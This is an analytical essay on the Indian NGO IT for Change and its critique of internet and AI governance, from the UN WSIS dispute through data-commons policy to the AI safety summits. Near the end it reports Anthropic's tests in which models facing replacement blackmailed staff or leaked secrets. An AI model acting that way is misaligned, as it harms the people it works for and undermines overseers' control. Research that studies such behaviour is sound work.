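# IT for Change and its Global South critique of AI governance

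## IT for Change and the UN internet summits, 2000 to 2016

IT for Change is a non-governmental organisation in Bengaluru, India, that works on digital technology and social justice through research, policy advocacy and field projects. It holds that AI governance has to begin with ownership, meaning who controls the data, computing power and platforms, who does the work, and who bears the burdens, and only then turn to the risks that arise when AI is used. It writes from the standpoint of the Global South, a political label for the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific with less wealth and less say in world rule-making. It developed much of this position before the current debate on AI, during a long dispute at the United Nations over who should make internet policy.

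### The organisation and its people

IT for Change registered in 2000 as a not-for-profit society under Karnataka state law. It has special consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council, which lets it attend UN meetings and submit statements. Its team grew to more than 55 people in 2024–25, and it filed 38 policy briefs that year, according to its social report. Much of its work is local and has little to do with global rules. Its *Annual Report 2022* (2024) describes teaching programmes in government schools and seven village information centres that the organisation runs with women's collectives in rural Mysuru.

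IT for Change's money has come largely from foundations, UN agencies and public bodies, many of them in rich countries. In 2012–13 it received Rs 16.7 million (about US$300,000). Its *Financial Statements* show that Canada's International Development Research Centre gave Rs 9.1 million of that and the Ford Foundation Rs 4 million. Its accounts for 2015–16 show UNICEF as a large funder, and another schedule of funds lists the Government of India and the Rotary Foundation. The Gates Foundation's *IT For Change* (2021) records a grant of $100,239 in November 2020 for advice on digital programmes. Northern money therefore partly funds a critic of Northern dominance. This doesn't refute IT for Change's arguments, but it is relevant because the organisation has demanded that groups taking part in internet governance disclose their funding.

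Anita Gurumurthy and Parminder Jeet Singh were mainly responsible for the UN work. Gurumurthy, a founding member, leads research on data, AI and feminist approaches to digital policy. Singh concentrated on internet governance and, according to the Berlin conference re:publica in 2019, was the first elected coordinator of the Internet Governance Caucus, the main civil society network on the subject. For years both used the title of executive director. Singh gave it up some time between 2022, when he still represented the organisation at a G20 civil society forum, and about 2024, when the World Economic Forum's *Parminder Jeet Singh* described him as having held the post "till recently". Some pages, including Aspen Digital's *Parminder Singh*, still list him as executive director. IT for Change's *ITfC Leadership Team* now lists Gurumurthy as executive director and Nandini Chami as her deputy,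 and the two lead the recent work on AI.

### What the summits left open

The UN held the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) in two parts, in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. The most disputed issue was the internet's addressing system. A Californian non-profit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), ran it under contract with the US Department of Commerce. The US government alone therefore had final authority over the root zone, the master file through which computers find addresses ending in .com or .in.

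Between the two meetings, a UN working group with members from inside and outside government studied the problem. Singh (2012) recounts in *Where did the mysterious CIRP come from* that the group ranked unilateral US control of the root zone among its highest-priority issues and offered the summit four models. Three of them included a new intergovernmental body for internet policy, with non-government participants as advisers or observers.

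Governments in Tunis could not agree on such a body. They instead created the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly UN meeting where governments, companies, civil society groups and engineers discuss internet policy as equals but make no binding decisions. The IGF came to represent multistakeholder governance, in which companies, civil society and technical bodies help make rules alongside governments. Governments also promised one another "enhanced cooperation", which paragraph 69 of the Tunis Agenda, the summit's closing document, defines as enabling governments to carry out their role in international internet policy "on an equal footing", but not in day-to-day technical matters.

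The text did not settle what enhanced cooperation would look like in practice. William Drake of Columbia Business School, a veteran of the negotiations, calls the wording "purposefully ambiguous" in CircleID's *Just Say What You Mean* (2025). Some parties came to read it as something all actors already contribute to, others as a stronger role for governments inside existing organisations, and others as a mandate for a new intergovernmental organisation with broad authority over the internet. IT for Change wanted a new organisation, though Singh would have disputed the part about broad authority.

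### The case for a body of states

Singh (2016) made the argument most fully in *Response to the Questionnaire of CSTD's Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation*. (The CSTD is the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development.) He first asked whether the internet raises important policy issues that cross borders, and thought a glance at the newspapers was enough to show that it does. The German chancellor feared that bots would manipulate an election. City regulators were struggling with global ride-hailing and home-rental companies, and digital firms could move their legal seats and data between countries almost at will.

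Singh argued that governments could not deal with these issues on an equal footing, because others were already making policy with worldwide effect. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, has a digital economy committee that writes principles meant for global use. US law affects people worldwide through US companies, which also make their own rules. A developing country unhappy with how a foreign corporation handled its people's data had no global forum to turn to.

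He concluded that the UN needed an agency for internet and digital issues, comparable to the World Health Organization. It would do research, especially for poorer countries, and build norms. An early task would be to help negotiate a framework convention, a treaty that sets general terms and leaves the details to later agreements, as the UN climate convention does. Part of ICANN's income from domain names could help fund the agency.

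Singh also considered the alternatives. He argued that the International Telecommunication Union, an existing UN agency, has a technical mandate and would handle social and economic policy badly. Leaving each sector to its own agency would miss what platforms, big data and AI have in common across sectors, and in the meantime trade negotiators would decide the big questions by default. He valued the IGF as a place to gather views, but it treats all participants as equals, and in his view a global corporation cannot be a government's equal when decisions are made.

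The underlying complaint is about money. In practice, a forum open to all is open to those who can pay to attend and lobby year after year, and the companies under discussion can pay the most. IT for Change writes of "inevitable corporate capture". Defenders of the model concede some of this. Alexander Klimburg, in CircleID's *Multistakeholderism and Its Discontents*, grants that there are "very real questions" about accountability, participation and even legitimacy. A contribution to the UN's 2025 review of WSIS, published by the UN's department of economic and social affairs (UN DESA), praises the model but says participation "remains uneven".

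Uneven participation does not show that a body of states would be fairer, though. Equal votes would make states only formally equal, because poor governments also struggle to staff meetings and master the material. Singh himself says developing countries are normally neither well organised nor well informed in defending their interests in global forums. His plan for a research arm, modelled on what the UN's trade body does for developing countries, would partly address this, and it needs a new agency less than the rest of his proposal does.

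### India's proposal and the charge of censorship

The idea had one real trial. IT for Change called for a UN body of this kind at an open meeting in New York in December 2010. In September 2011 it helped to organise a workshop in Rio de Janeiro for officials and civil society from India, Brazil and South Africa, where its background paper proposed a UN Committee for Internet-Related Policies (CIRP). On 26 October the Government of India (2011) proposed a committee of the same name to the UN General Assembly. Governments would make the decisions, four advisory committees would meet back to back with them, and the new body would take over the oversight of ICANN. An Indian newspaper criticised the diplomats for their links with the NGO. Singh replied that the officials had drafted the Rio recommendations among themselves, and that seasoned diplomats do not let a small NGO hoodwink them. Even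 if he is right, IT for Change still appears to have had considerable influence on the text.

Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a member of parliament from Karnataka, led the opposition in India. In Rediff's *Rajeev Chandrasekhar slams India's move to censor Internet* (2012), he said the plan would hurt free speech by moving the internet to a "government-run, inter-governmental, bureaucratically organised system". He complained that India had not consulted the public first. He also asked the prime minister to withdraw the plan, according to Saxena's *Rajeev Chandrasekhar Urges PM To Withdraw India's Proposal For UN Committee* (2012). Chaturvedi, in *For an unfettered Internet*, agreed that ICANN was too close to the US government but thought India's plan led "out of the frying pan into the fire", replacing one country's influence with control by many governments.

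Singh (2012) replied for the organisation in a newspaper column, *India's proposal will help take the web out of U.S. control*, arguing that India wanted to move an existing power of oversight from one government to all of them without expanding it. He said the OECD's committee worked in much the same way, with governments deciding and others advising, and nobody called that a takeover. He treated free expression as something progressive groups must fight for at the national level. Four years later, he added that the World Health Organization has not taken control of anyone's health policy and that UN treaties need the consent of all members.

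Singh has the stronger argument about the OECD. Chandrasekhar wanted to strengthen the existing multistakeholder process instead, but the IGF makes no policy, so rich-country governments would have kept making it elsewhere. Singh's reply on censorship is weaker. He described a UN agency that would build norms for what countries do at home as well as abroad, so free expression could not remain a purely national fight. States that censor would help write those norms as equals. The need for consensus would have offered some protection, since no government could have forced a censorship treaty on the rest. But it would also have let the United States block any treaty that bound its companies, and binding them was much of the proposal's purpose.

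Pranesh Prakash, who had been at the Rio meeting, took a position between the two camps. Writing in June 2012 for the Centre for Internet & Society, also in Bengaluru, he thought a body like CIRP "might well be the preferred option", given how poor the other options were. But he objected that India had defined the committee's mandate without limiting its powers, and that stakeholders would only advise. That seems the fairest reading of the proposal, which was never improved. By October 2012 India's junior telecoms minister was moving away from intergovernmental control, Index on Censorship reported, and in December India sided with the United States and the EU at a UN telecoms conference in Dubai.

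### From the Delhi Declaration to Guadalajara

After losing its government sponsor, IT for Change turned to allies in civil society. In February 2014 it helped to found the Just Net Coalition at a meeting in New Delhi, with several dozen organisations and individuals from different regions. The coalition's founding text, the Delhi Declaration, is reproduced in full in the coalition's *Contribution to the 2017 Open Consultation of the ITU CWG-Internet* (2016). The declaration's 23 principles describe the internet as a global commons, call for governance anchored in the UN, and reject any formal political power for corporate interests. They would also require non-governmental participants to disclose their funding and membership.

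The declaration answers the censorship charge more directly than Singh's column had. It requires any limit on online speech, and any surveillance, to have a strictly defined purpose and pass tests of necessity, proportionality and judicial oversight. At least on paper, these are the kind of limits Prakash had found missing. But another principle reserves internet policy for those who "legitimately and directly represent people". Many governments do not, yet enhanced cooperation would give every government an equal seat. The declaration has no rule for deciding which governments qualify.

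IT for Change has since accepted more of its critics' premise. In its *Annual Report 2023* (2025), the directors warn that governments are using the language of platform accountability to expand their censorship powers, and that "digital sovereignty" is now on the far right's agenda. Chandrasekhar could have endorsed this description, but the directors blame a market-first model for the problem and have not changed their remedy.

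Progress at the UN itself was slight. Singh sat on a working group on improving the IGF, where he and India's delegates pressed for the forum to issue recommendations, as the Tunis Agenda had foreseen. By his account, rich countries, business and the technical community blocked them. IT for Change's attempt to strengthen the IGF counts against the picture of it as an enemy of open forums. Singh then joined the second of two CSTD working groups on enhanced cooperation, for which he wrote his 2016 paper. The UNCTAD (2017) transcript of the group's September 2017 meeting records his objection that the draft wording was acceptable only alongside language on carrying out enhanced cooperation. Another participant, also in an UNCTAD transcript, thought it unfair to ask the group to settle the question of a UN body when the General Assembly had failed to. Drake counts both groups as failures. TechRadar's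 *The UN just made a significant decision on who governs the Internet* reported that the UN's twenty-year review of WSIS in December 2025 kept the multistakeholder model.

In 2016 the US government gave up its role in approving changes to the root zone, and no UN committee took it over. This resolved part of the original grievance, and Singh now said that CIRP should no longer include oversight of ICANN, the function that had drawn the most criticism. US jurisdiction remained a concern. Eight Indian groups, including IT for Change and Prakash's centre, pointed out that ICANN was still subject to US courts, where private parties had recently tried to seize Iran's .ir domain. They suggested four solutions, such as immunity under US law or incorporation under international law, and said explicitly that they were not asking for intergovernmental oversight. This position was more modest than the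 one in 2011 and harder to describe as a bid for state control.

Gurumurthy spoke at the opening of the IGF in Guadalajara, Mexico, on 6 December 2016. In *Anita Gurumurthy at the Internet Governance Forum 2016*, Gurumurthy (2016) argued that connecting everyone was no longer the hard part, because under digital capitalism it costs less to connect people than to leave them offline. The problem was what companies and states collected once people were online, and she hardly mentioned domain names. She wanted to keep the IGF but called for a "global digital compact" and a separate political process to develop worldwide norms and policies. As an example of what happens without these, she cited the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies had just set up to formulate best practices for the technology. She said industry standards had their place, but accountability needed a democratic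 rule of law. Singh used the same example in his paper nine days later and asked whether such work was not properly a task for democratic politics.

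## Data, platforms and women's work, 2017 to 2022

In Guadalajara, Gurumurthy had said the problem lay in what companies and states collect once people are online. Over the next few years, she and Singh developed a theory of why collecting data brings so much power and who should have that power instead. The theory is mainly economic, and privacy, which dominated public debate about data at the time, is a fairly small part of it.

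### How data becomes control

The central term is "digital intelligence". In *Digital Economy, Digital Industrialization*, a set of slides for the UN's trade and development body, Singh (2018) argued that digital technology separates intelligence from bodies, as industrialisation separated physical power from them. Large autonomous systems then use that intelligence to reorganise production and the rest of the economy. IT for Change also presents the term as a broader conception of AI that includes how people and digital systems interact. "Artificial intelligence" sounds like something engineers make, while "digital intelligence" can also include the contribution of the people whose activity supplied the data.

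DAWN and IT for Change (2023) apply this reasoning to agriculture in a background paper on feminism and digital policy. DAWN, or Development Alternatives with Women for a New Era, is a network of feminist researchers and activists from the Global South. Suppose a company offers the farmers of one district a free app with advice on sowing and pests, and each farmer enters facts about land, labour and crops. One farm's records are worth little, but the records of ten thousand farms show how much seed the district will need and how large the harvest will be, before any farmer or local trader knows. The company builds models from these records and keeps them as trade secrets. It can then sell seed, offer loans and quote prices to people who know much less than it does. The farmers still own their land, but they increasingly work to the company's plan. DAWN and IT for Change add that the skills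 of poor women farmers lose value in the process.

Online marketplaces similarly learn about a whole trade from the sellers who depend on them, and set the terms. According to the same paper, women's businesses tend to be small and short of working capital, so they struggle with high commissions and with rules on customer support and restocking.

The last step of the argument, that knowing a sector gives a company power to direct it, needs the most evidence. It holds only if farmers or traders have no alternative. If they had a good public advice service or several rival apps, the company would be well informed without being especially powerful. IT for Change regards platform markets as winner-take-all, which would explain why rivals don't appear. This is plausible for large marketplaces, where buyers and sellers attract each other, but less obvious for farm advice.

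### Community data

In *Economic Rights Over Data*, Singh and Vipra (2019) concluded that if most of the value of data comes from pooling it, individual rights would not capture that value. They argued that because valuable data is often aggregated or anonymous, groups should have collective rights over it as an economic resource. These groups ranged from a nation to a city, village or neighbourhood, and included groups of workers, traders and producers.

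Privacy law protects identifiable people, and typically lets them refuse collection of their data or demand its deletion. Once a company has removed the names, the law largely stops applying, though the data may keep much of its commercial value. Community data rights apply to this anonymized data. They concern who may use it and who gains from it, so a village might accept that a company collects data on its fields and still demand access to the results.

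In *The emerging framework for non-personal data protection in India*, Mishra and Agarwal (2026) criticise how India has handled the idea of a data commons, but their example of Google Maps illustrates its premise well. The app's traffic data depends on Google's technology, but also on contributions from phone makers, internet providers, government traffic systems and millions of travellers. Proponents of a commons see no reason for a single party to own data that so many helped create.

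Singh and Gurumurthy (2020) argued in *Data Sharing Requires a Data Commons Framework Law* that companies have little reason to follow government policies encouraging them to share data, because data is the most valuable resource in a digital economy. They concluded that the state must first set out each party's economic rights and obligations in law. Their *Economic Governance of Data* (2021) contrasted community rights with approaches based on individual rights and private property. Paying people for their own records, for example, would give each person very little and would not change who controls the pooled data.

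Deciding which community holds the right is harder. A delivery rider's route data contains information about the rider, other riders, the city and the national economy. All of these could be rights-holders on Singh and Vipra's list. Riders might want the data to bargain over pay, the city for planning, and a ministry for Indian start-ups.

### The committee on non-personal data

Singh soon had a chance to put the theory into law. In September 2019 India's electronics and IT ministry appointed a committee to advise on regulating non-personal data, meaning data that does not identify anyone. Kris Gopalakrishnan, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, chaired it. Its members included Singh and Debjani Ghosh, president of the software industry association NASSCOM, according to *Member Consultation*, a document from DSCI, an Indian industry body for data protection.

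The committee reported in July 2020. Its plan, summarised in PRS Legislative Research's *Expert Committee Report on Non-Personal Data Governance Framework*, divided non-personal data into public data, which government work generates; community data, meaning raw facts about a group of people, such as a power utility's records; and private data, which companies produce through their own processes. A community would exercise its rights through a "data trustee", such as the health ministry for citizens' health data.

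Anyone could ask a company or public body for data for government purposes such as national security, for public benefit, or to make competition fairer. Holders would have to supply raw data free of charge, but could charge a fair price for data to which they had added significant value. They would not have to share their algorithms. If a holder refused a request, a new regulator would settle the dispute. Companies above a certain size would also have to publish descriptions of the data they held, so that a start-up could find out what existed before asking for it.

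The plan resembles Singh's earlier papers, so he seems to have had real influence on it, although he was one of several committee members and the others had their own reasons for wanting data to circulate. According to Mishra and Agarwal, the plan was meant to open private companies' data to Indian businesses, with social benefits to follow. The committee found a legal basis for it in the Indian constitution's principle that the state should distribute the community's material resources for the common good.

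Critics first attacked the distinction between personal and non-personal data. Anonymous data often doesn't stay anonymous, because combining it with other datasets can reveal people's identities. The Logical Indian's *Non-Personal Data Governance Framework* gave the example of hospitals, which would have had to answer commercial requests for data derived from patients' records. Mozilla's *India's ambitious non personal data report should put privacy first* called for a working privacy law before India did anything else. Media India Group reported that the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, had asked the government to disband the panel and leave the matter to a data protection authority.

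The committee had acknowledged that no method of anonymisation is perfect and proposed special treatment for data that might expose individuals or harm a group. But Mishra and Agarwal find no guidelines or legal mechanism to support the promise of privacy in its revised report of December 2020.

They also set out the commercial objections. Companies invest heavily in their datasets, but under the revised plan they could not demand a market price for them or refuse a request on the grounds that it would hurt their competitiveness. The duty to share could also backfire, because personal data law governs any dataset that mixes personal and non-personal data, so a company could escape the duty by leaving personal details in. Free access might also help Big Tech more than small Indian rivals, since Big Tech has the computing resources to do more with shared data. This last objection is the most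 damaging for Singh, because it suggests that sharing data could widen the gap he wanted to close.

Some commentators accepted the principle. Bedi, Sinha and Nair (2020), in *CIS comments on the Revised Non Personal Governance Framework Report*, had no doubt that India needed rules for non-personal data. Nigam, in *Exploring community data rights over non-personal data*, saw substantial gaps in the committee's thinking but warned against discarding community rights because of them.

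The plan did not become law. A proposed bill would have covered both personal and non-personal data, but the government withdrew it, and India's 2023 data protection act covers only personal data. Mishra and Agarwal describe what remains as policies and technical systems for sharing data, which the government has built without a dedicated statute. The parts of the plan that suited the state therefore advanced furthest, while communities still have no enforceable right.

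### Self-sufficiency, and for whom

More broadly, Singh wanted developing countries to produce their own digital intelligence instead of supplying data to American and Chinese companies and buying back the results. He called this digital industrialisation and wrote a review of it for the Commonwealth Secretariat, *Digital Industrialisation in Developing Countries* (2017). In his 2018 slides, he presented it as an agenda for cooperation among countries of the Global South.

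Singh argued in *Economic Rights in a Data-Based Society* that the public sector must learn to collect data, turn it into intelligence and run intelligent public services. To do so, it would need access to community data held by private companies. He thought a lack of political will was a bigger obstacle than a lack of technical skill.

There is a reasonable case for national control. A village cannot build an AI model or make a multinational hand over its records, but a government can at least try. If a foreign company would otherwise keep everything, national control may be the only realistic way for a community to get anything.

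Gopalakrishnan said that under the committee's plan, companies would also have to share raw data with the government, which would act as custodian or trustee, according to The Quint. The revised report let non-profit bodies serve as trustees as well, but its definition of a community covered almost any group with common interests, including an entirely virtual one. People belong to many such groups and would struggle to know which trustee spoke for them. A ministry could also both hold the data and serve as the trustee meant to protect people from its misuse. Mishra and Agarwal cite a 2019 press report that India's road transport ministry had sold two databases to private buyers without proper consent.

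In the farming example, the plan would have let an Indian start-up obtain the district's raw data for free. This might break a foreign company's hold on the district, but the farmers would receive no payment and have no vote on who became their trustee. On this evidence, Singh's programme served the state and domestic companies first and communities only indirectly. His theory did not require that result, but it had no rule for when a nation and a village disagree.

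### The feminist critique

IT for Change's work on gender takes a much warier view of the state. Between August 2021 and December 2022, the organisation and DAWN convened a working group of 36 feminist researchers and practitioners from the Asia-Pacific, Africa and Latin America. The group produced the background paper and a manifesto, *The Declaration of Feminist Digital Justice* (DAWN and IT for Change, 2023).

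The group accepted the familiar finding that AI systems discriminate. Its paper says that skewed data and models, and punitive uses of them, shut women, immigrants and poor people out of jobs, housing and welfare, and it criticises design teams that lack diversity. The declaration lists removing bias among its goals, but also calls for AI to produce public value and redistribute wealth, and for binding law in place of voluntary ethics, because removing bias from a system can still leave work and profit unfairly divided.

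Rating systems on gig platforms illustrate the group's point. They reward people who work very long hours, which the paper calls a "male breadwinner" logic. A woman who breaks up her day to look after children gets a lower rating, even if the software has no data on her sex and applies the same formula to everyone. A specialist in algorithmic fairness could reasonably call this bias too, since a neutral rule hurts one group more. An engineer could change the formula, but in most households the woman would still provide the childcare.

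The group argues that unpaid care is a hidden subsidy to platforms. Paid work depends on someone cooking, cleaning and raising children, and platforms pay for none of this. By treating workers as independent contractors, they also avoid paying for sick leave and social insurance. The declaration describes a compact between digital capitalism and the patriarchal household, in which the household keeps a woman at home and the platform offers her paid tasks to do there. She fits these around her other duties, so "flexible" work can mean a second shift. The group's proposed remedies are largely outside technology policy: universal social security, public investment in care, and access to care as a fundamental right.

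The state adds to the problem when it automates welfare. Digital welfare systems usually depend on identity documents, which women, refugees, and black and indigenous people often lack, so a system meant to prevent fraud can cut off those who most need help. Linking databases also creates a risk that a leak could expose people such as sex workers and trans people. The declaration demands safeguards against unfair denial of benefits and rejects any surveillance of sexual and reproductive life.

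These warnings are hard to reconcile with having a health ministry as trustee for the nation's health data. Yet the same declaration calls for peoples to have full sovereignty over their data, as they do over natural resources, and for public money to build sovereign AI infrastructure in the poorest countries. It also calls for democratic control of such systems and the participation of people whom patriarchal institutions have excluded. This is a better answer than the committee's, but it does not specify who would enforce those conditions against a government that ignored them.

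### Indian women on Amazon Mechanical Turk

The feminist argument rests partly on IT for Change's own fieldwork. In 2021 Gurumurthy, Zainab and Sanjay published *The Macro Frames of Microwork*, a study of Indian women on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where businesses and academics, known as requesters, post small tasks such as tagging images, transcribing audio or answering surveys. Requesters set the pay, add a 20 per cent fee for Amazon, and can reject finished work without paying for it. Each rejection lowers a worker's approval rate, which affects which tasks she sees next. Indians can work on the site but cannot post tasks. Using earlier surveys, the study estimates that about 7,600 Indian women are on the site on any given day.

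Finding women to interview was difficult. The researchers posted a short survey as a paid task and received 51 responses, some of them duplicates and some from men posing as women. Five participants came from the survey, five through contacts and workers' WhatsApp groups, and one through a Slack group. The researchers interviewed these 11 women by phone, in calls lasting 35 minutes to an hour. Ten lived in Tamil Nadu and one in Kerala, and their median age was 25. Most had degrees, and nearly all described their families as middle class.

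The interviews support the argument about care. Several women took up the work because their husbands or parents did not want them to work outside the home. Most requesters are American, so tasks appear at night in India, after the housework is done. One woman slept from eleven in the morning until mid-afternoon and kept her computer on for the rest of the day.

Getting onto the site could be expensive. Amazon had restricted new accounts from outside the United States and did not explain its refusals, so a grey market in accounts developed. One woman paid 100,000 rupees (about US$1,370) for an account, and another gave half her earnings to a cousin whose account she used. A third registered for free in 2020. Once on the site, the women had little recourse. One spent three days on a $100 writing task, but the requester rejected it and ignored her email. A woman with 11 years on the site knew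 20 to 25 people whose accounts Amazon had suspended since the pandemic began, and only two or three had got them back.

The pandemic reduced the supply of tasks. One woman's income fell from around 20,000 rupees a month to 3,000 or 4,000, while others earned the same as before by working longer. Some of the remaining tasks were surveys about the pandemic, which included questions on whether the worker had attempted suicide. The researchers admit that their study added to the burden of recounting such experiences.

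The study is good evidence of how the platform can treat people, but its sample is too small and too interconnected to be more than weak evidence of how often this happens. The researchers interviewed eleven women out of thousands of workers and reached many of them through one another. Women who had given up on the site were unlikely to be included. The researchers interviewed no men or American workers, so the comparisons with both rely on the women's impressions and on other research. Several women believed that Americans got easier tasks for more money. They may well be right, since some tasks were open only to US workers, but the study has no platform records to measure the difference in pay.

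Gurumurthy and colleagues also claim that economic need is a consistent theme, in contrast to Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri's 2019 book, which found that Indian workers had reasons beyond money. The interviews are inconclusive. Some women had become their family's main earner, though some of them only recently, because of the pandemic. Another said she was upper middle class and had not needed a job. She enjoyed buying jewellery for her daughter without asking her husband for money, told the interviewers "I love AMT", and wished only that Amazon would make her permanent.

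The women's work was less closely tied to AI than the study's language implies. The study says that such work fuels AI, which is true of tasks such as image tagging. But the women also described entering data from shopping receipts and filling in academic surveys, and the study does not estimate how much of their work trained AI systems. One woman guessed that a requester called ML Data Lab might be doing something with AI. Another had never thought about her place in the chain until the interviewer asked.

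The recommendations go well beyond Amazon. They include public childcare and transport, a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and an international minimum wage standard for platform work, to be developed by the International Labour Organization. Such a standard would stop companies from pitting workers in different countries against each other. The study argues that workers in rich countries would gain because fewer jobs would move abroad, but that could also mean less work for Indian women if requesters use them because their pay is low.

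### The 2020 keynote

Gurumurthy had linked data, labour and gender in an argument about AI before most of this work appeared. In 2020 she gave a keynote in New York at the Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics and Society, organised by the AAAI and the ACM, two leading professional bodies in computing.

She argued that the effects of AI had by then become systemic. According to IT for Change's *Making the AI-Development Connection at the AIES Conference 2020*, she put the "intelligent corporation" and its pursuit of data at the centre of this change. In her account, such companies in effect set rules for people who had no part in making them, and exploited workers' data and women's bodies to extend their markets. She told the ethics conference that AI governance had to address data ownership and economic democracy as well as institutional ethics.

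Trade law was the most concrete part of the case. She argued that trade deals had taken away the economic and political autonomy of states in the Global South by letting data leave their countries, strengthening trade secrets and restricting access to AI innovations. India's experience later that year partly supports her argument. The committee wanted companies to hand over data that they might regard as trade secrets, and Mishra and Agarwal point out that World Trade Organization rules oblige India to protect such secrets. But India was still free to draft the plan, and much of the resistance came from Indian critics who feared their own government. Her claim that Southern states had lost their autonomy was too strong, and she did not address what those states might do with the power she wanted them to regain.

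## Its verdict on frontier risk and the AI safety summits, 2023 to 2026

Gurumurthy had asked an ethics conference to start from data ownership. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, several governments focused instead on frontier risk, meaning severe harm from the most capable AI models, such as help with weapons or loss of human control. IT for Change sees this focus as part of the problem with AI governance.

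### Two submissions to the UN

In March 2024 IT for Change responded to *Governing AI for Humanity*, the interim report of an advisory body set up by the UN Secretary-General. It welcomed the report as a first step towards closing a gap in global digital policy and made four main recommendations, none of which concerned frontier risk. It said that AI governance should rest on rights and address historical injustices, and that those rights should be non-negotiable in any risk assessment. It also said that people should have a say in what AI is for and how it is designed and deployed, as part of a right to self-determination, and that the final report should cover ecological harm in more depth.

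Seventeen researchers, thirteen from Oxford and four from New York University, answered the same consultation as individuals. In the Global Priorities Institute's *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity*, they complained that the report contained only a brief and qualified mention of existential risk, by which they meant human extinction or something similarly bad and irreversible. They proposed borrowing the precautionary principle from the UN's Rio Declaration on the environment, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent serious or irreversible damage. They also wanted governments to rehearse AI emergencies and agree in advance how to respond if AI development crossed certain thresholds of capability or computing power.

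The two submissions are mostly compatible. The Oxford and New York group asked how bad an outcome would be and whether anyone could reverse it, while IT for Change asked whose rights were at stake and who would decide. The group also applied precaution to large-scale harm to vulnerable populations, which IT for Change would have had little reason to oppose.

They come closer to conflict over open models. The researchers warned that once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), others can remove its safeguards and nobody can withdraw it. They suggested that developers could share safe services and keep the weights private. But a country that gets only the service still depends on the developer, and Singh wanted digital industrialisation to end that dependence.

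### From Bletchley to Delhi

Gurumurthy and Chami reviewed the AI summits in *AI regulation talk*, an essay published by Bot Populi in March 2026. Governments had met at Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). According to the essay, governments began with a broad idea of safety, in which the state owed its people a duty of care. At Seoul, they narrowed it to malicious uses, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, and to thresholds for severe risk, which companies volunteered to set for themselves. In Paris, US Vice President J.D. Vance attacked excessive regulation, and the final statement merely "noted" the voluntary commitments. In Delhi, more than 90 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that still relied on "industry-led voluntary measures".

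The essay overstates its starting point, the agreement reached at Bletchley. It says participants agreed that governments should presume models dangerous until someone proves them safe. The UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) uses nearly the same words, but only to suggest, in a list of more ambitious ideas for later summits, that this might be right in "certain circumstances". The actual agreements were more modest. A number of countries and companies backed state-led testing of the next generation of models before release, and countries supported a scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to the UK Government, participants also acknowledged that developers must assess new models rigorously before and after deployment.

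Governments therefore never held the precautionary position that the essay accuses them of abandoning. A version of the idea did survive in the chair's summary, which describes "gates" that a model would have to pass once it reached certain capabilities. At Seoul the companies promised something similar, but they would decide for themselves whether a model passed. This fits Gurumurthy and Chami's larger complaint better than it fits their account of the history.

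Two of their dates are also wrong. Donald Trump took office and revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety in January 2025, not February, and the US election was in November 2024, not early 2025. Neither error affects the argument, since all these events came before the Paris summit.

### Whether frontier risk is speculative

IT for Change's bluntest statement on the subject came a month later in *AI Governance from the South*, a brief based on a roundtable that it and its partners convened alongside the Delhi summit. Shobhit S. and Sanjay (2026) wrote in the brief that the focus on AI safety confines governance to "technical and often speculative risks" and leaves existing economic inequalities unaddressed. They make two claims here, that frontier risks are often speculative and that attention to them crowds out present harms. The essay adds that voluntary commitments do not restrain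 companies. A reader can accept any one of these claims and reject the others, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

The complaint about speculation was common in 2023. Trade unions and civil society groups called Bletchley a "missed opportunity" partly for this reason, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one*. The summit's own discussions partly supported the complaint. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a collection of roundtable summaries, reports that participants concluded existing models posed no existential risk, made attacks only slightly easier for unskilled people, and were fairly easy to control because they needed human prompting and generally failed at long-term plans. But participants also found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future models.

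Researchers have since tested part of this worry. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported tests of 16 models from several developers. Misalignment means that a model pursues ends its developers did not intend. Each model could read and send emails in a simulated company. When the company planned to replace the model, or its new direction conflicted with the model's assigned goal, models from every developer sometimes blackmailed staff or leaked secrets. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to reach their goals, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

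These results were public well before Shobhit S. and Sanjay wrote their brief. Because the tests used invented situations, the results are weak evidence of how often models would behave this way in practice, and even weaker evidence about extinction. But a risk that researchers can produce and study in a test is no longer merely speculative. Anthropic also released its code, so the company's critics can repeat the tests.

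Evidence about weapons is harder for outsiders to judge, because much of it comes from AI companies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, cites OpenAI's finding that some of its models, before safeguards, were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Readers who distrust the companies may discount this finding, but they would then need someone else to run the tests.

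IT for Change's position also contains a tension. Gurumurthy and Chami end their essay by calling for a precautionary approach to AI, which means acting before the evidence is complete. Anyone who accepts this approach can still reject a risk as too remote or too costly to guard against, but not simply because it is uncertain. On this point the essay is closer to the Oxford and New York researchers than to the brief.

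### What became of the Seoul promises

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), required each to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. Each company also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

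The text gave companies a lot of discretion. They could change their approach if they publicly explained why, and could withhold sensitive commercial information. They were to set thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including, "as appropriate", the governments of the countries where they had their headquarters. A country whose people only used the models had no guaranteed role. Gurumurthy and Chami do not mention this clause, although it clearly illustrates their complaint about the South's exclusion.

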